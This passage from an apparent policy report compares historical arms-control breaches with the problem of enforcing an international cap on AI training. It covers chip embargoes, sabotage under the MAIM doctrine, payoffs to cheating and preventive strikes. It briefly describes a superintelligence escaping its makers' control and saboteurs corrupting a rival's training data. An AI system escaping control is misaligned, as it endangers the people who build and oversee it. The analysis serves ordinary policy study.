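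American intelligence was slow to find the radar, considering its size. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site—Arms Issue Symbol* reported that a satellite first detected it in July 1983, after several years of construction. The Reagan administration was cautious in public at first, calling the radar "almost certainly" a violation in 1984, but it dropped the qualification in February 1985, according to the newspaper report *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, published that year.

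Some Soviet officials privately agreed. In an internal note of December 1986, Katayev (1986), an arms specialist on the Communist Party's staff, wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because its antenna faced inwards. In public the government kept claiming that the radar was for tracking objects in space, and it accused the United States of breaking the treaty with its own new radar at Thule, in Greenland. But in 1987 it began to make concessions. It let a group of Americans tour the site, which was almost unheard of for a secret military installation, and in October it stopped construction.

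According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*, a Soviet official offered in July 1988 to take the radar down if the United States promised to observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years. He still denied that the radar was a violation. Gorbachev wanted a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, but the Americans refused to conclude one until the radar was gone. In September 1989 his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the American secretary of state, James Baker, that it was a warning radar after all. A month later Shevardnadze publicly called the radar "a clear violation". The Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* reported in May 1990 that demolition had only just begun.

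In this case, the United States soon detected the violation and was willing to act on it. It had a photograph that settled the main legal question, and it kept up the accusation for six years. It also had something to withhold, but it had to wait for a Soviet leader who wanted it. The wait did little harm because the radar never went into operation.

American hardliners were right that the radar broke the agreement, but they misread the motive. They thought it showed that the Soviet Union was preparing to fight a nuclear war, whereas Shevardnadze told Baker that the planners had picked the site for convenience and to save money. A government might likewise break an AI agreement for a fairly ordinary reason, such as finishing a medical model without waiting for permission, and its rival would probably assume the most threatening one.

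### Russia's 9M729 missile

The 1987 INF Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft. Its on-site inspections ended in 2001, and after that each side relied on its own intelligence.

Russia began developing a forbidden missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* describes how Russia disguised the tests. Russia first fired the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty permitted for a weapon meant for ships or aircraft. It then fired the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Together the tests let Russia develop a mobile land-based missile with a forbidden range. Russia was also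 testing permitted missiles at the same site, and Coats thought it had counted on these for extra cover.

The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) describes how slowly the United States moved from suspecting Russia to accusing it. American intelligence had noticed worrying activity by 2008. The Obama administration began telling members of Congress in late 2011, raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it of violating the treaty in July 2014. Even then, the administration did not name the missile or say how it knew.

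The Diplomat's *US Intelligence Chief Clarifies the Nature of Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018) suggests that this silence was partly because Russia had divided its tests into two sets of launches. An analyst had to connect the two sets to see the breach, and publishing the connection would have revealed how closely the United States was watching both.

Russia continued the programme after the accusation, finishing flight tests by 2015 and deploying the missile in December 2016. A joint commission that the treaty had created for such disputes met in 2016 and 2017 without progress. Russia said that the missile flew less than 480 kilometres, and it accused the United States of putting launchers in Romania that could fire forbidden missiles. In July 2018, four years after the public accusation, America's NATO allies first said jointly that Russia appeared to be in violation, and that December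 they fully supported the American finding (NATO, 2019).

In January 2019 Russia offered to put its 9M729 missile on display. The United States replied that a display would not show how far the missile could fly, and demanded that Russia destroy it. Neither side changed its position, and the INF Treaty ended on 2 August 2019, six months after the United States gave notice. Russia kept the missiles. According to *The Moratorium That Was None* (2025), an online analysis of the 9M729's range, Russia claimed for some years to be observing a voluntary moratorium on deploying weapons of this range, then gave it up on 4 August 2025.

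When the INF Treaty ended, the United States regained the right to build the banned missiles, but Russia already had them. The American strategist Fred Iklé had foreseen this kind of outcome in a 1960 study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*. He argued that the risk of discovery deters a violator only if it expects to lose more from discovery than it gains from the violation. Iklé described the violator's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even", because if the injured country merely arms itself to match, the violator may end up no worse off than it would have been without a treaty.

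The United States had detected the breach, and two administrations were willing to say so. But they had no response that Russia feared more than it wanted the missile, and they may not have wanted to save the treaty. In what he calls speculation, Krepon suggests that Russian generals wanted back what Gorbachev had given up, and that the American military was also content to be free of the limits.

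### How long each step took

The table counts years from the start of each breach. It splits the German case in two because the army's evasions in the 1920s and Hitler's expansion proceeded at very different speeds. The starting dates for the radar and the 9M729 are approximate.

| Breach | Start | Detection | Public accusation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's secret General Staff | 1920 | 3–4 years | 5 years | 7 years: inspectors leave |
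| Germany's expansion under Hitler | Late 1933 | Under 1 year | About 1½ years | Over 1½ years: Britain accepts a larger German navy |
| Soviet biological weapons | 1975 | 4–5 years (suspicion); 14 years (a defector's account) | 5 years | 17 years: Russia admits the programme |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | About 1980 | 3 years | 4 years | 9–10 years: admission, then demolition |
| 9M729 missile | About 2005 | 3 years | 9 years | 14 years: the treaty ends |

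In the radar and missile cases, other governments spent at least twice as long responding to the breach as they had taken to notice it. Faster detection alone would have shortened these cases only a little.

A three-year delay before detection was tolerable for weapons that took most of a decade to build and test, but it would be far too long for AI. At the speeds worked out earlier, a site with 100,000 H100s could complete 37 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in three years. Detection should be faster now, since commercial satellites photograph most of the Earth's land every day and a new site the size of the radar would be hard to miss for long. There is less reason to expect the steps after detection to speed up. Image quality had little to do with the six years between the first American suspicions about the 9M729 and the public accusation.

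### What four cases can support

These four cases are a poor sample because they are famous. The table cannot include breaches that nobody discovered, so it makes detection look more reliable than it is. It also leaves out breaches that governments settled quietly. Wasil and colleagues mention that the United States and Russia resolved their disputes under START I, a 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, through diplomacy and a joint commission. Few people remember those disputes because nothing dramatic followed.

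The cases are also not independent, because three of them concern Moscow and involved some of the same institutions. Germany's case differs from the rest because the victors imposed the Treaty of Versailles on a defeated country. Many people in Britain came to think its terms were unfair, which weakened their desire to enforce it. A treaty that the United States and China negotiated as equals would not have that particular weakness.

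In three of the four cases (Germany, the radar and the missile), other governments had good evidence well before the matter ended. Even if the four were a random sample of all secret breaches, the 90% confidence interval for the true share with such early evidence would run from about 25% to 99%. The cases are therefore almost no guide to how often detection fails to produce a remedy, but they do show that it can fail even when the evidence is good and the accuser is a great power. Hatz makes a similar distinction in her review of nuclear comparisons, arguing that history can supply useful warnings about AI even if the technologies differ too much for anyone to copy the policies.

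### The closest match to a data centre

A large undeclared data centre would be most like the Krasnoyarsk radar. Both are big, fixed and visible from above, and both have plausible innocent uses. The ABM Treaty restricted where the radar could stand and which way it could face, so the Americans could identify a violation without knowing what the radar was for. The MIRI draft's rule on declared sites would work in much the same way.

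The comparison fails when the forbidden training takes place at a declared site. Biopreparat is then the better match, since a visitor to one of its institutes would have seen equipment that could make either vaccines or weapons. A developer could also split its training, much as Russia split its tests of the 9M729, by combining the results of two runs that each stayed below the cap into a model that the agreement would not have allowed it to train in a single run. Inspectors would have to connect the two runs, as American analysts had to connect the two sets of launches.

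Even an undeclared data centre differs from the Krasnoyarsk radar in how quickly it becomes useful. The Soviet Union worked on the radar for several years without finishing it, so the United States lost nothing by waiting. A gigawatt data centre might take a year to build on Finke's figures, and it could train a model within weeks of opening. If its owner held out for six years, as the Soviet Union did, before agreeing to demolish it, the data centre would already have trained models years earlier.

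## What could enforcers do to a great power, and at what risk?

When the United States caught Russia testing a forbidden missile, it could not threaten anything that Russia feared more than losing the missile. Enforcers of the reference agreement would have a better economic weapon than the League had, because a few companies outside China make nearly all the best AI chips. But a chip embargo takes years to have much effect, too long to stop a training run that takes weeks. Sabotage or an air strike might stop the run in time, but would risk war with a nuclear-armed country.

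### Italy's oil and China's chips

An oil embargo was the League's best economic weapon against Italy, and its members never used it. Italy had almost no oil of its own. Most of its supply came from League members such as Romania and the Soviet Union, and normally less than a tenth came from the United States. In February 1936 a League committee of experts concluded that an embargo by all members would take up to three and a half months to work, provided American companies sold Italy no more than usual. Otherwise, the embargo would only make Italy's oil more expensive. President Roosevelt had asked the companies to hold back, but he had no legal power to stop them, and their sales had risen.

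The experts reported 83 days before the war ended, so an embargo that started then would probably have come too late. One that began with the other sanctions, on 18 November, would have been effective by early March. But Mussolini had let it be known that he would treat an oil embargo as an act of war, and the British and French governments kept putting off the decision. According to Hitler's interpreter, Mussolini later told Hitler that an oil embargo would have forced him out of Abyssinia within a week, but the experts' estimate is more believable.

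The supply of AI chips is much more concentrated than the oil trade was. It depends on TSMC in Taiwan, ASML in the Netherlands, American chip designers, above all Nvidia, and the two South Korean companies and one American company that make nearly all the fast memory the chips need. If China broke the reference agreement, Washington could organise an embargo with a few friendly governments, whereas the League had to persuade about fifty.

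China also makes AI chips, but the Dutch government does not let it buy ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines. In June 2025 an American official told Congress that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. By the end of 2025, Chinese engineers had built a prototype of such a machine but had not yet made working chips with it.

Chinese companies still wanted American chips in 2026, and the American government was willing to let them buy some. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) describes figures that a congressional committee released in November. Nvidia and its rival AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million capable but older chips to companies with Chinese ties. By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 of them. The buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon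 had identified as linked to the Chinese military. On Epoch AI's figures, China had computing power equal to about 2 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, so delivering every approved chip would have raised that total by more than 40%. Nvidia said that it had made only limited shipments and had stopped.

On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close another route, in which Chinese companies rent chips in other countries and use them over the internet, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026). Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), quoting the Wall Street Journal, listed Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil as countries for which exporters would now need licences. Four days later the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that no further limits on the older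 chips were necessary.

American policy changed direction within the year. Commercial interests influenced it, as they had influenced the League's choice of sanctions. A treaty might make the policy steadier, but Nvidia's shareholders would lose money from the first day of an embargo, and they would have a strong case for delay whenever the evidence of a breach was doubtful.

### Why an embargo works slowly

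Italy burned its oil and had to keep buying more, whereas AI chips keep working for years after delivery. An embargo would leave China with the 2 million H100-equivalents it already has. A twentieth of them could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about a month. A government planning a covert project would also stock up beforehand.

The embargo would hurt China over a longer period. Suppose China starts with 9% of the world's computing power and adds nothing, while everyone else's doubles each year. After two years China's share is 9 ÷ (9 + 91 × 4), or about 2.4%. This decline would matter a great deal to a government that wanted to lead in AI or sell AI services to its own people, but less to one that wanted a single dangerous model, because better algorithms would keep reducing the number of chips needed.

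The embargo also would not work if the United States were the violator, because China would have to persuade Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands to cut off a country they rely on for their defence. China could blockade Taiwan instead, which would stop most of the world's supply of advanced chips, but a blockade would be much closer to war than to a sanction.

China can threaten an embargo of its own. It refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in the magnets of electric cars, wind turbines and missiles, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Since April 2025, it has required exporters to get a licence for each sale of seven of these metals. In October 2025, it announced much wider controls that also covered foreign goods made with Chinese rare earths, a method the United States had long used for chips. After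 trade talks with Washington, China suspended the wider controls for a year.

AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported on 9 November that China had extended its pause on new rare earth controls by only two months. Two weeks later, China also added two months to its suspension of a ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, some of which chipmakers need. *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), from the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes a researcher who saw the second extension as a sign of goodwill, but it also lets China bring the ban back at the end of January. China never suspended a separate ban on sales to the American military.

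An American president who wanted to punish a covert Chinese project would have to expect China to withhold rare earths, causing shortages in car factories and missile plants within months. Italy had no comparable hold over Britain's economy in 1935. Other countries have rare earth deposits and could build refineries, just as China could eventually build its own chipmaking machines. Each side's embargo would therefore do the most damage in the first few years, and both governments would know that using an embargo gives the other side a reason to become self-sufficient.

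### Sabotage

A hacker who ruined a training run in its second week would stop it far sooner than any embargo could. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that governments would use this kind of sabotage against any rival that seemed close to dominating the world through AI. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google.) All three think states will break treaties that are not backed by a threat of force.

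"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a ladder of increasingly serious actions, beginning with espionage. Insiders or hackers might then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model performs worse than its owner expected. The next steps are open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. According to the paper, missile strikes would probably be unnecessary.

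If every government knows its rivals can sabotage its AI projects, none should expect to finish a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Moving a data centre underground would be a poor defence, because construction would take three to five times as long, or three to five years on Finke's figure of 12 months for a gigawatt site, and saboteurs could interfere throughout.

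MAIM's proponents present it mainly as something that can begin without a treaty, but its tools could also back one up. The reference agreement would also set a clear line that triggers a response, which critics say MAIM lacks. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the line need not be exact. For example, American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on essential services could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where the threshold is. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with a rough line, fully automated AI research, and refine it through talks and inspections.

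Critics also doubt that a government could tell when to act. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, describes how American officials could see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence. They might also miss a real bid. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a strong model that had needed far less computing power than its American rivals, and senior American officials said it had surprised them.

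The article warns of a spiral in which a government that expects an attack on its own project has a reason to attack first, and its rival can reason the same way. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but think this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. Their reply is fair for a race but less convincing for an agreement that both sides are keeping, because mistaken sabotage would damage something that was working.

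There is also disagreement about how much time enforcers would have. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, argues that once AI systems fully automate AI research, superintelligence might be only days or weeks away, too soon for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years. Both sides need a condition stated in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, that there is a level of progress outsiders can detect and interrupt before it is too late. Nobody can check in advance whether such a level exists. A cap on training runs is meant to avoid this problem by setting the limit well before the point of danger.

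Quiet sabotage also has a weakness as a deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often go wrong on their own, which would help to hide an attack. But a developer that blamed the failure on a software fault would try again. Equally, a government might blame a rival for an ordinary breakdown and retaliate.

Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, object that threatening to sabotage another country's AI is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total power is the real aggression and that stopping it is self-defence. They may well be right in an extreme case. But Japan also claimed self-defence after Mukden, and other governments would have to judge a saboteur's claim from whatever evidence it was willing to show them.

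### When would cheating pay?

A government deciding whether to cheat has to weigh the chance of getting away with it against the penalty for getting caught. Let *p* be the chance that other governments catch a covert project in time to stop it, and *q* the chance that an unseen project succeeds. If success is worth *G* and the penalty is *C*, then cheating pays when

(1 − p)qG > pC

For example, if p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, the left side is 0.4 × 0.2 × G = 0.08G and the right side is 0.6C, so the gain has to be more than 7.5 times the penalty.

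This assumes that the other governments stop whatever they catch. The League's members did not stop Italy's invasion, so Italy kept its conquest even though everyone could see the invasion and the chance of detection was close to 1. To allow for this, let *p* be the chance of detection alone, *r* the chance that detection leads others to stop the project, and *q* the chance that a project nobody stops succeeds. The condition becomes (1 − pr)qG > pC. The numbers in the table are invented, including those for Italy.

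| Case | p | r | q | Cheating pays if G is more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original illustration | 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 | 7.5C |
| Better detection | 0.9 | 1 | 0.2 | 45C |
| Detected projects stopped only half the time | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 4.3C |
| Better algorithms, so a small hidden site is enough | 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.7C |
| Italy in 1935 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.1C |

Italy took Ethiopia and faced eight months of partial sanctions. Japan's penalty was even lighter. Detection was certain in both cases, but it did not deter either country because it had few consequences.

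In the AI cases, detection has a large effect as long as governments act on it. Raising p from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the gain needed to justify cheating six times larger. Better algorithms make cheating more attractive, because a project that needs fewer chips is harder to find and more likely to succeed. In the fourth row, a government would cheat even for a gain somewhat smaller than the penalty.

Enforcers would find it hard to impose a large penalty. The RAND researchers argue that the threat of sabotage might not deter a determined government, because a sabotaged project leaves the government roughly where it would have been had it never started. If it stood to lose only half a million H100s, the penalty would be their price, nearly $16 billion in 2025. In the original illustration, cheating would then be worthwhile for any gain above $120 billion, which is well under 1% of China's annual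 GDP.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful even if it does not prevent the attempt. A violator would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and its refusal to stop would reveal its intentions to other governments, which could then justify stronger measures. In the formula, this lowers q and may raise C. An embargo lasting several years would raise C much further, but the governments imposing it would bear costs too for as long as it lasted.

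### Would a government restrain itself?

Enforcement would be much easier if the government tempted to build the forbidden project were afraid of it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that such a government should be afraid. The case for an American race to superintelligence, as the paper describes it, assumes that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want above all to survive. The paper argues that racing is a terrible idea on those same assumptions.

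A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have strong reason to attack the project before it was finished, and the project would be too large to keep secret. If the project succeeded, a system strong enough to defeat the Chinese or Russian armed forces could also destroy its makers if they lost control of it, and haste would make that more likely. Even if they kept control, the system would give whoever ran it so much power at home that American democracy might not survive.

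The two researchers conclude that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back if the other does too, and races only because it expects the other to race, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by cheating whatever the other does.

Some made-up scores show the difference. Suppose a government rates restraint by both sides at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 2, and holding back while the rival races at 0. If *t* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint scores 4t on average and racing scores 3t + 2(1 − t). Restraint is better when t is above two-thirds, so inspections could prevent a race by making each government confident enough that the other will hold back. But if the government rates racing alone at 5, racing is better at every value of t, and inspections would only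 make it more confident that it could beat its rival.

How a government rates racing alone depends on how dangerous it thinks superintelligence is. Suppose that losing control would be nine times as bad as success would be good. A 10% chance of losing control then reduces the expected benefit to zero (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0). A minister who puts the chance at 1% would still expect 90% of the benefit of success. Because AI companies disagree about the risk, a minister could easily find experts to support the lower figure.

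Officials might also accept the danger and race anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that competition could lead governments to tolerate a greater than 10% risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind. During the Cold War, some people said they would rather be dead than red. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but he was not facing a rival who was about to test one first.

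A government may even sign without believing in the danger, because a cap slows its rival. Dodge and Hochberg suspect China of this motive. Such a government would want strict enforcement against the country in the lead but would have no reason of its own to comply.

The argument from shared danger is strongest for systems that could plausibly defeat a nuclear power. It gives much less reason to respect the MIRI cap, which forbids many models that would endanger nobody. Katzke and Futerman also say that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That may be true of a crash programme at an isolated site, but a training run just over the cap would look much like the legal runs just under it.

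### Striking without proof

Fear of a hidden project can cause a war even if no project exists. Debs and Monteiro (2014) studied this in *Known Unknowns* with a mathematical model in which one state may invest in arms that would greatly increase its power, and another may attack to prevent it.

If the second state can see the first state's investment in arms, there is peace. The first state doesn't arm because it knows the second would attack rather than let the balance of power change.

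If the investment may stay hidden, there is no such stable arrangement. If the first state never armed, the second would have no reason to attack, so the first could safely arm in secret. But if the first always armed, the second would always attack, and arming would be pointless. So the first sometimes arms in secret, and the second sometimes attacks on incomplete evidence. Some of these attacks hit a state that was not arming. Debs and Monteiro use the 2003 invasion of Iraq as their example. They also find that the more effective preventive attacks are, the more likely they are to hit innocent states.

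A simplified example, again with invented numbers, shows how poor monitoring leads to a mistaken attack. Suppose a strike on a rival's data centres would do the attacking government 10 units of harm, counting retaliation, while a successful covert project would do it 200. The strike is worthwhile once the chance of a project exceeds 10 ÷ 200, or 5%. The government starts with an estimate of 20%, then searches and finds nothing.

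If the search would have found a real project half the time, finding nothing lowers the chance that one exists only to 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 11%. The government attacks, although it would be wrong about eight times out of nine. If the search would have found a real project 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 2.4%, and the government does not attack. Good inspections would protect an innocent country from its frightened rival, which gives that country a good reason to admit inspectors.

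The example also shows a problem with relying on shared fear. If the government put the harm from a hidden project at 2,000 instead of 200, it would attack whenever it saw more than a 0.5% chance that one existed, and even the better search could not reassure it. Governments that believe superintelligence is more dangerous have more reason to keep the agreement, but they also need less evidence before they attack.

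### What bombing did to Iran's nuclear programme

Iran's nuclear programme is the best recent case of force against a dual-use technology, since the machines that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Israel began bombing the programme on 13 June 2025, and the United States soon joined. In 12 days they destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. The attackers said Iran was getting too close to a weapon (Murphy, 2026, *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*). The IAEA said it had no credible sign of a coordinated weapons programme. But Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, far above what power stations need, and had 440.9 kilograms enriched to that level, enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment.

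Estimates of the damage vary because they measure different things. According to the European Leadership Network's *Significant achievements, yet Iran's nuclear challenge remains unresolved*, the strikes set the programme back several years and severely reduced its ability to enrich uranium on an industrial scale. But Iran would not need industrial-scale enrichment to make a few bombs. In *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say*, Slattery, Landay and Banco (2026) reported that American agencies estimated Iran would have needed nine months to build a weapon before the strikes and a year afterwards, a delay of three months.

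A longer war followed in 2026. It was aimed mainly at Iran's conventional forces, and by May it had not changed the American estimate. In August, an expert quoted in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) judged that Iran's "capability is largely still there". An analyst in Arab News' *Iran nuclear program ‘set back’ but not wiped out* was more positive. He thought rebuilding would take a lot of time and money, though he did not think the gains were permanent.

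The strikes also left inspectors knowing much less about Iran's nuclear sites. Until the first day of the bombing, the IAEA had access to every nuclear site that Iran had declared. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, November 2026) reported that, 17 months later, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Inspectors had not returned to any of the bombed sites.

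That month the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran replied that it could not discuss monitoring while under military threat (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). *Iran’s Nuclear Program After the Strikes* (Arms Control Association) warns that the attacks may also have given Iran a stronger motive to build a bomb. Diplomacy had earlier secured more access. Under a previous agreement, Iran sent much of its enriched uranium to Russia and accepted inspections well beyond the usual ones (Bunn, *The Iran War*, 2026). President Trump withdrew from that agreement in his first term.

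Some of this would probably carry over to an AI agreement. A country whose data centre was struck would likely expel inspectors from all its others. Its researchers would still know how to train the model. Trained weights would be even harder to destroy than Iran's uranium, because copies can be kept in many places at once.

In other respects a data centre is an easier target than Iran's enrichment plants were. Some of those plants were under mountains, whereas the largest computing sites are above ground and depend on power lines and cooling towers that missiles could easily hit. An embargo would also make the chips hard to replace. An attack early in a training run might therefore delay an AI project for longer than the bombing delayed an Iranian nuclear weapon.

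### Violators with nuclear weapons

The bombing of Iran is a poor guide to attacking a great power, mainly because Iran had no nuclear weapons. The United States and Israel could bomb it for months and decide for themselves when to stop. Even so, in October 2026, seven months after the war began, the American vice-president was still demanding a "meaningful" cut in Iran's capacity to enrich uranium.

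China had about 600 nuclear warheads in early 2025, and the United States has several thousand. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American effort to keep Iran from getting the bomb, which fits the method of attack but not the likely response. A strike on a Chinese data centre would kill Chinese citizens on Chinese soil, and nobody could be sure how Beijing would respond.

Nuclear weapons do not rule out every use of force between great powers. Katzke and Futerman think a government might judge a limited attack, by hackers or with conventional missiles, to be safer than letting its rival finish developing the AI. The country attacked would not want a nuclear war either. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest reducing the danger by building data centres far from cities and agreeing in advance on how responses would escalate. These measures would help, but they depend on both governments staying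 calm while one of them believes it is about to lose its independence.

The size of the risk matters more than whether a strike is possible. A government that put the chance of catastrophe from a covert project at 1% would be foolish to accept a 2% chance of nuclear war to stop it. At 30%, the same risk could be worth taking, but the evidence to support that estimate might not exist until late in the project. Cyberattacks carry less risk of escalation, so enforcers would probably try them first and might never go further.

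League members had more freedom to use force in 1935 than enforcers would have against a nuclear power today. British naval commanders expected to beat Italy at sea, and Britain could have closed the Suez Canal to Italian troopships. Britain held back partly because it might lose warships it would need later against Japan or Germany. A government that attacked China or the United States over a training run would risk nuclear retaliation against its cities.
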